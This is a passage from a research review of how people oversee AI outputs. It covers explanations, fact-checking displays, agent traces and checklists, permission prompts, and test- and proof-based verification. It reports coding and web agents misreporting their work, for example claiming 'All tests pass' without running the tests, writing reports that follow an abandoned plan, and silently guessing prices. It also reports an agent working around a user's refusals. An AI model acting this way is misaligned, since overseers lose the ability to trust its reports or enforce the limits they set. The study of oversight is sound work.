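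The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They classed written rationales for multiple-choice questions, for example, as verifiable in two interactive experiments that succeeded and as unverifiable in others that did not. A skeptic could argue that the results shaped the classification.

### Tests of the argument

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows why so many earlier studies had seemed to favour explanations. The AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people alone detected deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI reached 87.0%, and the two together reached 74.6%. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they are judging any better.

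Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation in the form of highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks, even when an expert had written them.

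This average combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, and so may have learned to rely on it less.

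These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, since highlighted words do not let a reader verify the AI's verdict on a review. But Fok and Weld also worked on the experiment with Bansal, and its results were among those they were trying to explain, so the experiment is not an independent test of their argument.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined a much larger body of evidence, 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to them.

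Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. The combination outperformed both when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This is a difficulty for human oversight, because people add least where the AI is better than they are.

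The null result for explanations is not strong evidence against Fok and Weld's theory, because it averages over every type of explanation. If most types don't let people verify the answer, the theory also predicts little effect on average.

In their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI still did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the two alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but these comparisons were exploratory. We would also see larger gains if explanations simply made people defer more to a system that was better than they were.

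Readers can check each line of a worked maths solution, but seeing the working did not improve students' judgements in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The 19 students judged AI answers to competition problems correctly 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. The sample was small, and these students could evidently judge most of the answers without help. The working did help AI raters that had to respond without reasoning first, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. So a checkable explanation may be most useful to someone who could not otherwise judge the answer.

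Zhu and colleagues also tried to make errors easier to detect, but used only AI raters. Rewording the explanations did not help, and neither did adding language that reflected the model's confidence. Adding new material did help, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or the results of an external fact-check. The information limit derived by Guo and colleagues would lead us to expect this.

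### The DeepMind fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of displays for overseers. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain what they implied, and give a verdict. A program checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. On its own, the assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual non-specialist raters recruited online judged 75.1% correctly, and majority votes among them were correct for 80.6%.

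Since the AI was better overall, the researchers looked for the sentences on which people might still be better. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and calculated

confidence = outputs with the most common verdict ÷ all remaining outputs.

The combined system used the AI's verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and the majority vote of the human raters otherwise. This rule sent 280 sentences to people, who judged 71.3% of them correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI, a difference of about 30 sentences. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose 0.62 because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

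They then tested which display helped people most with the 280 sentences. One of the ten conditions gave no help, and the other nine showed different selections from the assistant's output. Each rater took part in only one condition. The figures below are for individual raters, not majority votes.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
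| Search results and quotations | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

The other five conditions used further combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Raters in all five scored slightly, but not significantly, above 67.3%.

Quotations with search results were the only display that significantly improved accuracy. The evidence is modest, since the p-value was 0.023 and the researchers compared nine displays with one baseline. Raters with quotations also did not do significantly better than raters in six of the other eight assisted conditions.

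On sentences the assistant got right, quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to roughly 79%. On sentences it got wrong, raters scored 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without help, so there was no sign of over-reliance. Showing reasoning and verdicts along with the quotations cut the odds of a correct rating on these sentences by about 54% compared with no help. The odds fell by about 47% when raters also saw a confidence score, and by 30% when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score. A verdict alone lowered accuracy slightly, but not significantly.

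For the main result, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations, and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy on all 1,918 to 91.3%. That is 3.6 points better than the AI alone, on a task where the AI outperforms people.

But practice may explain some of the improvement, because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part in this one, while the 89.3% for unassisted people came from the first round. In a later round, individual raters without help scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The combined system reached 90.3% with majority votes from unassisted raters and 90.5% with votes from raters who saw quotations. Showing these practised raters the assistant's full output, including confidence scores,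 reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%.

Perhaps the raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so quotations saved them little effort, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Whatever the reason, a company that tests a display on new staff can't assume it will still help them months later. Some of the researchers behind this work have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. Its first aim is to build better judges by combining people and AI.

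### Why verdicts misled people and quotations did not

The rule for choosing the 280 sentences made the assistant's verdicts especially risky to follow. Over the whole set, a rater who always agreed with the assistant would have been right 87.7% of the time, much more often than most raters were on their own. Fok and Weld argue that following a better adviser is sensible even when that adviser turns out to be wrong. On the 280 sentences, though, the assistant was less accurate than the raters. About four in ten of its verdicts were wrong, and in those cases its reasoning supported the wrong verdict.

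The same assistant produced the quotations and the verdicts, but Jain and colleagues note that the evidence may still have been sound when the verdict was wrong. In that case, a rater who saw only the source could draw the right conclusion from it. Raters also had to compare a quotation with the sentence to use it, a step they could skip when given a verdict.

The assistant's confidence scores on these sentences were never above 62%, and the researchers had told raters to read them as the chance that the assistant was right. Many raters evidently followed its wrong verdicts anyway. The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on the assistant's mistakes than those without help.

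Every form of assistance also increased the time raters spent on each sentence, and search results increased it most. Quotations seem to have improved accuracy partly by getting raters to read more, so, unlike Steamer's rate display, they did not reduce the effort of evaluation.

Evidence can save time when people would otherwise have to read a whole document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third group had an AI-written explanation.

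Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of errors people made differed greatly. The last two columns show the approximate error rates that the reported averages imply if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Display | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
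| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

So an overseer with explanations would have looked almost as accurate as the others while letting through more than twice as many errors. However, the experiment was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Participants who saw explanations did not rate them as more trustworthy than the other groups rated their articles or paragraphs, but they did place more trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

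For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal, participants were most accurate with the full text, although the advantage over the three paragraphs was not statistically significant. Participants with only the paragraphs tended to reject such answers, perhaps because they could not confirm them. Irons and colleagues suggest offering more than one kind of support, so that users can choose.

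### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation lets the overseer verify an answer only if it leads them to a passage that supports the claim. The cited work may not exist. *GhostCite* (2026) uses a program to look for such cases by searching for the title, but a matching title does not show that the work supports the claim. DeepMind's check on quotations goes further by ruling out invented wording, but the researchers warned raters that a genuine quotation could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

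*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology doctors first answered questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. They judged that only 60.6% of the sources supported the AI's answers, although 80.2% of the answers had at least one supporting source.

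Overall, the system raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Support from a source was also a useful signal, since the system was right 92.9% of the time when the doctors found at least one supporting source and 65.8% when they found none.

Doctors resisted the system's errors less often when a source seemed to support them. When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if none of the sources seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the experiment did not assign supportive sources at random. A doctor who already found the system's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. Still, the doctors seem to have been good at rejecting a wrong answer when they noticed that its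 citation didn't support it, but vulnerable when the text appeared to fit.

This complicates Fok and Weld's example of a factual question with a trusted source. A doctor can read the source to verify that it agrees with the answer, but judging whether it applies to the patient in the question also requires medical knowledge. An interface could at least open the source at the relevant passage and keep the claim beside it. If it shows only a numbered link, the overseer can see that a citation exists but not what it supports.

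### What confidence displays leave unmarked

Highlighting uncertain passages can save an overseer from rechecking a whole document. But *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of each passage, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted passages. It advises designers to avoid any visual style that implies this.

Marking uncertain claims is most dangerous when a model is consistently wrong. Many methods estimate uncertainty by asking a model the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary. If the model makes the same false claim every time, the estimated uncertainty is very low, so the interface doesn't mark the claim.

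DeepMind's routing rule has the same limitation, because its confidence score measures agreement between repeated outputs. The AI made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences, about 111 of them in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences where the AI was confident enough for the system to accept its verdict, so human raters' votes could not correct them even with a better display.

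## Showing the steps an agent took

When an agent searches websites, does calculations and gives an answer, one bad step can make the answer wrong. Quotations beside the answer may not reveal that step, so most agents also display a trace, a record of what they did. In experiments, better traces have usually made checking faster and left people more confident. There is much less evidence that they help people catch more errors.

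### Too much detail or too little

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for its user, produces a typical trace. The trace begins with a plan, which the user can edit. As the agent works, the trace lists each action under the step it belongs to and adds a short summary of each group of actions. A second panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots. At the end, the agent gives its answer and summarises what it did.

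Usually, few of an agent's steps bear on whether its answer is right. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) marked the steps a person would need to see to verify the answer in 96 runs by web agents. On average, three of the 12 steps in a run qualified. The rest were steps such as loading home pages, scrolling, abandoned searches and failed clicks. Coding agents often take many more steps. In 5,851 sessions recorded from real developers and analysed in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), the agent took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims in its final report.

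Reports that short have to leave most things out, and these mentioned only about one action in eleven. The bigger problem is that an agent can report an outcome it did nothing to establish. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them.

Designers must choose between a full log, which contains the faulty step but makes it hard to find, and a readable summary, which may omit it. Watching the agent work does not solve this problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

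### The aquarium task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem at Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with daily tickets, if they went four times a year. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two. The calculation is simple:

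saving = 4 × (price of one day's tickets) − (price of annual passes).

Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. The five-year-old needs a ticket for each of the four visits, so an estimate that is $5 too high makes the saving $20 too high. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three found the right answer.

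The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, because a visitor has to tick a box to claim residency. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Neither problem affects the arithmetic, so someone who checked the multiplication and subtraction would find nothing wrong. Participants in the third study often made this kind of check, confirming a calculation or that a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

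### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that linked to screenshots. A checklist showed the requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

Applied to the aquarium task, these designs would treat the two problems roughly as follows.

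| Display | Guessed youth price | Residency assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | One line among many, if the agent recorded the guess | An unticked box in a screenshot |
| Flowchart | Hidden inside a step such as "find ticket prices" | Absent, since leaving a box unticked is not an action |
| Citations | A price that links to the agent's own text instead of the aquarium's website | Visible only if the text mentions it |
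| Checklist | An unmet requirement to find the youth price | An item in the list of assumptions |

The checklist shortens the semantic distance because it starts from what the person needs to know. But it would expose the guess only if the agent had recorded it as a guess. The researchers filled in the displays by hand and followed the agent's account, so they ticked any requirement the trace recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

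Participants judged two wrong outputs and one correct output with each display. On the wrong outputs, they were right 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the checklist. These percentages match 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so only three judgements separated each display from the next. The tasks also differed between displays, and the checklist's tasks may have been easier. Participants spent about 525 seconds per output with the checklist, compared with 390 with each of the others.

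Participants' comments help explain the ranking. One preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other two displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any." Others found it hard to connect the checklist to the sequence of events, and participants went back to the full trace more often with the checklist than with the other displays.

### Faster checks, but no more errors caught

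The third study therefore attached the checklist to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half the outputs were wrong.

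Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard trace and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgements in 48. The reported averages imply the breakdown in the second and third rows below.

| | Standard trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
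| Average confidence when accepting a wrong output | 3.6 out of 7 | 4.8 out of 7 |

The false acceptance rate was 46% with both displays. The new display helped participants find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they missed one.

With only 12 participants, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, so the checklist could have made people's judgements moderately worse or much better. The interval for the time taken to find errors also includes zero. The interval for confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 1.88. The study gives good reason to worry about false confidence, but it can't show that checklists fail to improve accuracy.

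The results are harder to apply to a real product because the annotations were handmade, and software that produced the checklist would make mistakes of its own. But the researchers deliberately copied the agent's false claims into the checklist as green ticks, which may have caused some of the false confidence. A system that checked each requirement independently might do better. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays that would matter to someone in a hurry.

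Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HANSEL, a system that automatically picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's filters and search terms in place. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park when the user asked for Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page. Unlike a summary, a live page also lets the user make new observations.

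Fourteen people used either HANSEL or an ordinary display with source links to check eight answers and submit the correct ones. Both versions included the full trace. When they submitted the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that was not significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, they were right in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL (67.9%) and 17 of 28 without it (60.7%). Average confidence rose much more clearly with HANSEL, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly.

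*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Twenty people answered questions about ten runs by coding agents faster and more accurately with a visual trace than with the ordinary log. But the study tested how well people understood a run and located its errors, and someone asked to locate an error has a reason to search that an overseer at work may not have.

### Why a sensible plan is weak evidence

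Participants in the Microsoft studies who accepted a wrong output often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan is evidence of a correct result only if wrong results tend to come from worse plans. In the aquarium example, the sensible plan is to look up the prices, multiply by four and subtract, and the agent can follow that plan whether it finds the youth price or makes one up.

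Suppose 20% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and its plan looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with correct outputs and 90% of the runs with wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable-looking plan should then lower their estimate of the chance of error only from 20% to about 19%.

Agents also depart from their plans, abandoning an average of 28% of planned steps in the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare plans with actions. The further a run departed from its plan, the more the final report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore be reassured that they match in the very cases where the agent did something different. This is a problem even if the agent's displayed reasoning is faithful.

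A departure from the plan is not a sign of bad work. Departures did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code. An agent may drop a step because it has learned something that makes the step unnecessary.

### What the agent never looked for

A trace records what an agent did, so it has no entry for a search the agent never made. Another task in the first Microsoft study was to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website. In most of the failed attempts, the agent did not scroll down to the recipes in the appetiser section. The participant could confirm that every recipe on the agent's list was real and contained tuna, but this would not reveal the missing ones. A participant in the third study said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

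A checklist can reveal some omissions. If someone writes down before the run that the agent must cover the whole appetiser section, the requirement stays on the screen until the agent meets it. HANSEL can also reveal an omission by showing an empty evidence panel. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from "domain knowledge" without consulting a page. An empty panel would alert the user to this.

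But a requirement that nobody thought of will be missing from both the checklist and the trace. Two participants in the third study became suspicious when the display listed few assumptions or none. That seems sensible, because agents make many small choices they do not report, often by taking the easiest route. At the Seattle Children's Museum, where all the prices are on one page, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. It made the opposite assumption at the aquarium, where claiming residency took an extra click.

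### When the standard changes during the task

A checklist also works best when the person's requirements stay the same, but participants often changed theirs. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but decided this was "probably good enough." Others added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once they saw the output. Aquarium prices varied from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Each is a defensible reading of the request, so whether an answer was right could depend on the person.

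Some of these changes are improvements, because people learn what they want by seeing what is available. But an overseer can also lower the standard to fit what the agent produced. A list of requirements written in advance would at least make this visible, since the overseer would have to remove or overrule an item to accept the output. Several participants wanted to edit the requirements and have the agent act on their edits.

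Shifting standards also make oversight harder to measure. In the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their definition of success when a participant changed the task. In the later studies, they chose questions whose answers were either correct or incorrect. The accuracy figures therefore do not measure how well these displays would help someone who is still deciding what to ask for.

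### Approval prompts

Reviewing a trace afterward cannot stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder, so many agents ask for permission before they act. However, their prompts often give the overseer little to judge from. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in working products show a single line of raw command. Richer displays, such as plans or diffs (the lines a change would add and remove), appear with less common kinds of approval.

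Users may be unable to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. Approving this routine-looking prompt allows any code in the file to run. The paper links 105 of the 290 reports it analyses to failures of user review. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative.

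People also see too many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% approval rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have found an error.

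Anthropic's experiment is more informative. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent on coding tasks, and partway through each session the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check would block safe ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes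 changes to live systems themselves.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating past approvals as a guide to what a user wants to allow, as designers sometimes do. Repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool that learned from it could grant permissions the user never meant to give. Refusal also has limits, as one interviewee found when the agent responded to several refusals by trying another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that the strongest warnings go to the actions that are hardest to reverse.

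An agent can also ask for checks less often and at better times. Zhou, Roy and colleagues treat this as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). Frequent checks take up the person's time, but if the agent asks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time, including the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. These results show gains in speed and satisfaction, but not in the share of errors caught.

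### How developers review coding agents

Developers who have a full trace often don't read it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These users rarely followed the agent's logs during a run. Many treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, skimmed its summaries, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They reduced the risk of this approach by usually giving the agent small tasks that they could test separately.

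They also tended to trust the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The display showed this developer all the code, but they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Other evidence suggests that AI-written code can get more attention than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on the AI-written code. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the reviewers were being more careful or the code needed more work.

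Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did. This gap is serious because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any mark in the code. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions, while 69% said line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

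These are developers' own accounts of their habits, so they are closer to what Dissanayake and colleagues call perceived oversight, a person's assessment of their own checking, than to effective oversight, which requires finding and fixing the defect.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to allow several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, although careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to refuse risky actions.

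Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives some reason to doubt rules that rely on making overseers aware of a danger, such as the AI Act's clause on automation bias.

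## Tests and formal proofs that check the output for the overseer

Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents wrote. A program can do part of the review by checking the output against a specification, a statement of what must be true for the output to count as correct. The overseer writes or approves the specification, and then has to judge it and the checking program instead of the output, however long the output is. This saves a lot of work if the specification is short and clear, but some specifications are as hard to judge as the output itself.

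### One faulty function, checked four ways

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, asked programmers to judge AI-written versions of a small function that had to return the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text or, if there was a tie, the tied pair that comes first in the alphabet. An AI system might write a function that counts the pairs correctly but settles a tie by returning whichever tied pair appeared first in the text.

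A unit test runs the function on one input and compares the result with a known answer. In "banana", the pairs "an" and "na" both occur twice, so the right answer is "an". The faulty function also returns "an", because that pair appears first, so the test passes even though its author remembered to include a tie. The text "nanan" would expose the fault, since "na" appears first there.

A property test states a rule that every output must satisfy, and the computer tests the function on thousands of random inputs. Here the rule might be that no pair is more common than the one returned, and that no equally common pair comes earlier in the alphabet. Random texts would soon include a tie that the function settles wrongly. But an author who forgot about ties might write only the first half of the rule, and the faulty function would pass every time.

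A formal proof can establish that the function satisfies a rule on every possible input, including those nobody would think to try, but not that the rule is the right one. The faulty function always returns a pair that no other pair outnumbers, so a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the function obeys the shorter rule.

A live display shows the values a program computes at each line as it runs. For "banana", it would show a count of two beside both "an" and "na". It doesn't check whether the result is correct, so the overseer has to notice the tie and remember what the function should do about it. But it can draw attention to a case that nobody thought to put in a test or a rule.

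### Whether seeing code run improves judgement

Ferdowsi and colleagues gave 17 programmers five AI suggestions for the letter-pair function and five for an analysis of data about dogs. Eight programmers had a live display, and the other nine had to run the code themselves and print any values they wanted to see. All six failures came from the group without the display. In three, the programmer submitted a function that settled ties wrongly, and in the other three, the programmer ran out of time before judging the dog data.

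The groups did not differ significantly on either task (p = 0.206 for both), so the results are weak evidence that the display improves accuracy. They are more informative about how people found the fault. Five of the eight programmers with the display saw from the intermediate counts that two pairs were tied, whereas only one programmer without it found the fault that way. One of those who missed the fault had relied on an incorrect comment in the code saying that ties were settled alphabetically.

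Earlier research on checking results by eye is also mixed. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), one study of people checking data reported that this method was successful, and another reported that it can lead to overconfidence.

There is stronger evidence for a tool that proposes tests. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system that generates several candidate programs and several tests, and then asks the programmer about the tests that best separate the candidates. It scores each test by how evenly it divides them:

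score = smaller group ÷ larger group,

where the two groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. A test that splits the candidates in half scores 1, and a test that they all pass scores 0. The programmer says whether the proposed result is right, and the system discards every candidate that disagrees with the programmer's answer.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks in which they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without the tool and 84% of the time when they approved or rejected two proposed tests. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without the tool. They reported less mental effort with both versions.

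Some of the improvement was automatic, because Fakhoury and colleagues had selected tests that would eliminate at least one wrong program before the participant chose. Still, the tool addresses the main difficulty in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where programmers had to think of a test that revealed the mistake themselves. The tool would not help if every candidate program contained the same mistake, since no test would separate them.

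One task shows why approving a result is easier than supplying it. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone shown a test with the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test with the wrong answer 3. In another task, though, both proposed results were wrong and everyone rejected them. If a user makes a mistake at this stage, the system discards all the correct programs.

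### Judging the specification

A specification can fail because the request was ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs twice, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Only the person who made the request knows which they meant. Showing them the two results would resolve the ambiguity faster than asking them to read a formal rule.

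A specification can also match the request but omit a requirement, so that it permits wrong outputs. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. It also needed to require that every shared element appear in the result.

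An automated method found this gap. It starts from examples with known correct outputs, changes those outputs, and measures

completeness = altered outputs that the specification rejects ÷ all altered outputs.

A low score means the specification accepts many wrong outputs. Across a larger set, the method also found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying mistakes. However, the score is informative only if the altered outputs resemble mistakes that programs make in practice.

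These results fit Kaufman and Murali's experiment, since an assertion is a short specification, so displaying a specification clearly may not be enough. An interface could also show the overseer examples of what the specification permits, such as the empty list, to accept or reject. Fakhoury and colleagues' results are encouraging for this approach, although they tested examples of a program's behaviour rather than of what a specification permits.

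### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians have taken executable checks furthest. A proof assistant is software that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, so the overseer doesn't have to. Lean is the proof assistant mathematicians use most. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

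The Lean website gives a short example proof that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. The example first defines a number n as prime if it is greater than 1 and no number between 1 and n divides it. It then states that for every n greater than 1, there is a prime that divides n. The proof has two cases. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. If not, some number between 1 and n divides n, and a prime factor of that number also divides n.

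Every proof also rests on axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, including one that lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which would reveal whether its author had assumed the difficult part instead of proving it.

Finally, a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. The overseer needs to trust the kernel but not the proof's author, who may be careless, dishonest or an AI system. In this respect the kernel is more like the water tank's rate meter than like an AI critic.

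But the kernel takes the definitions as given. Suppose someone accidentally swaps two letters in the prime-factor example's definition of a prime, so that n counts as prime if n does not divide any k between 1 and n. No number divides a smaller positive number, so every number greater than 1 now counts as "prime". The theorem is still true, because each of these numbers is a "prime" factor of itself, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Its name and wording would be unchanged, but it would no longer be about primes. A reader could discover the mistake by trying to prove that 4 is not prime, which is impossible under this definition.

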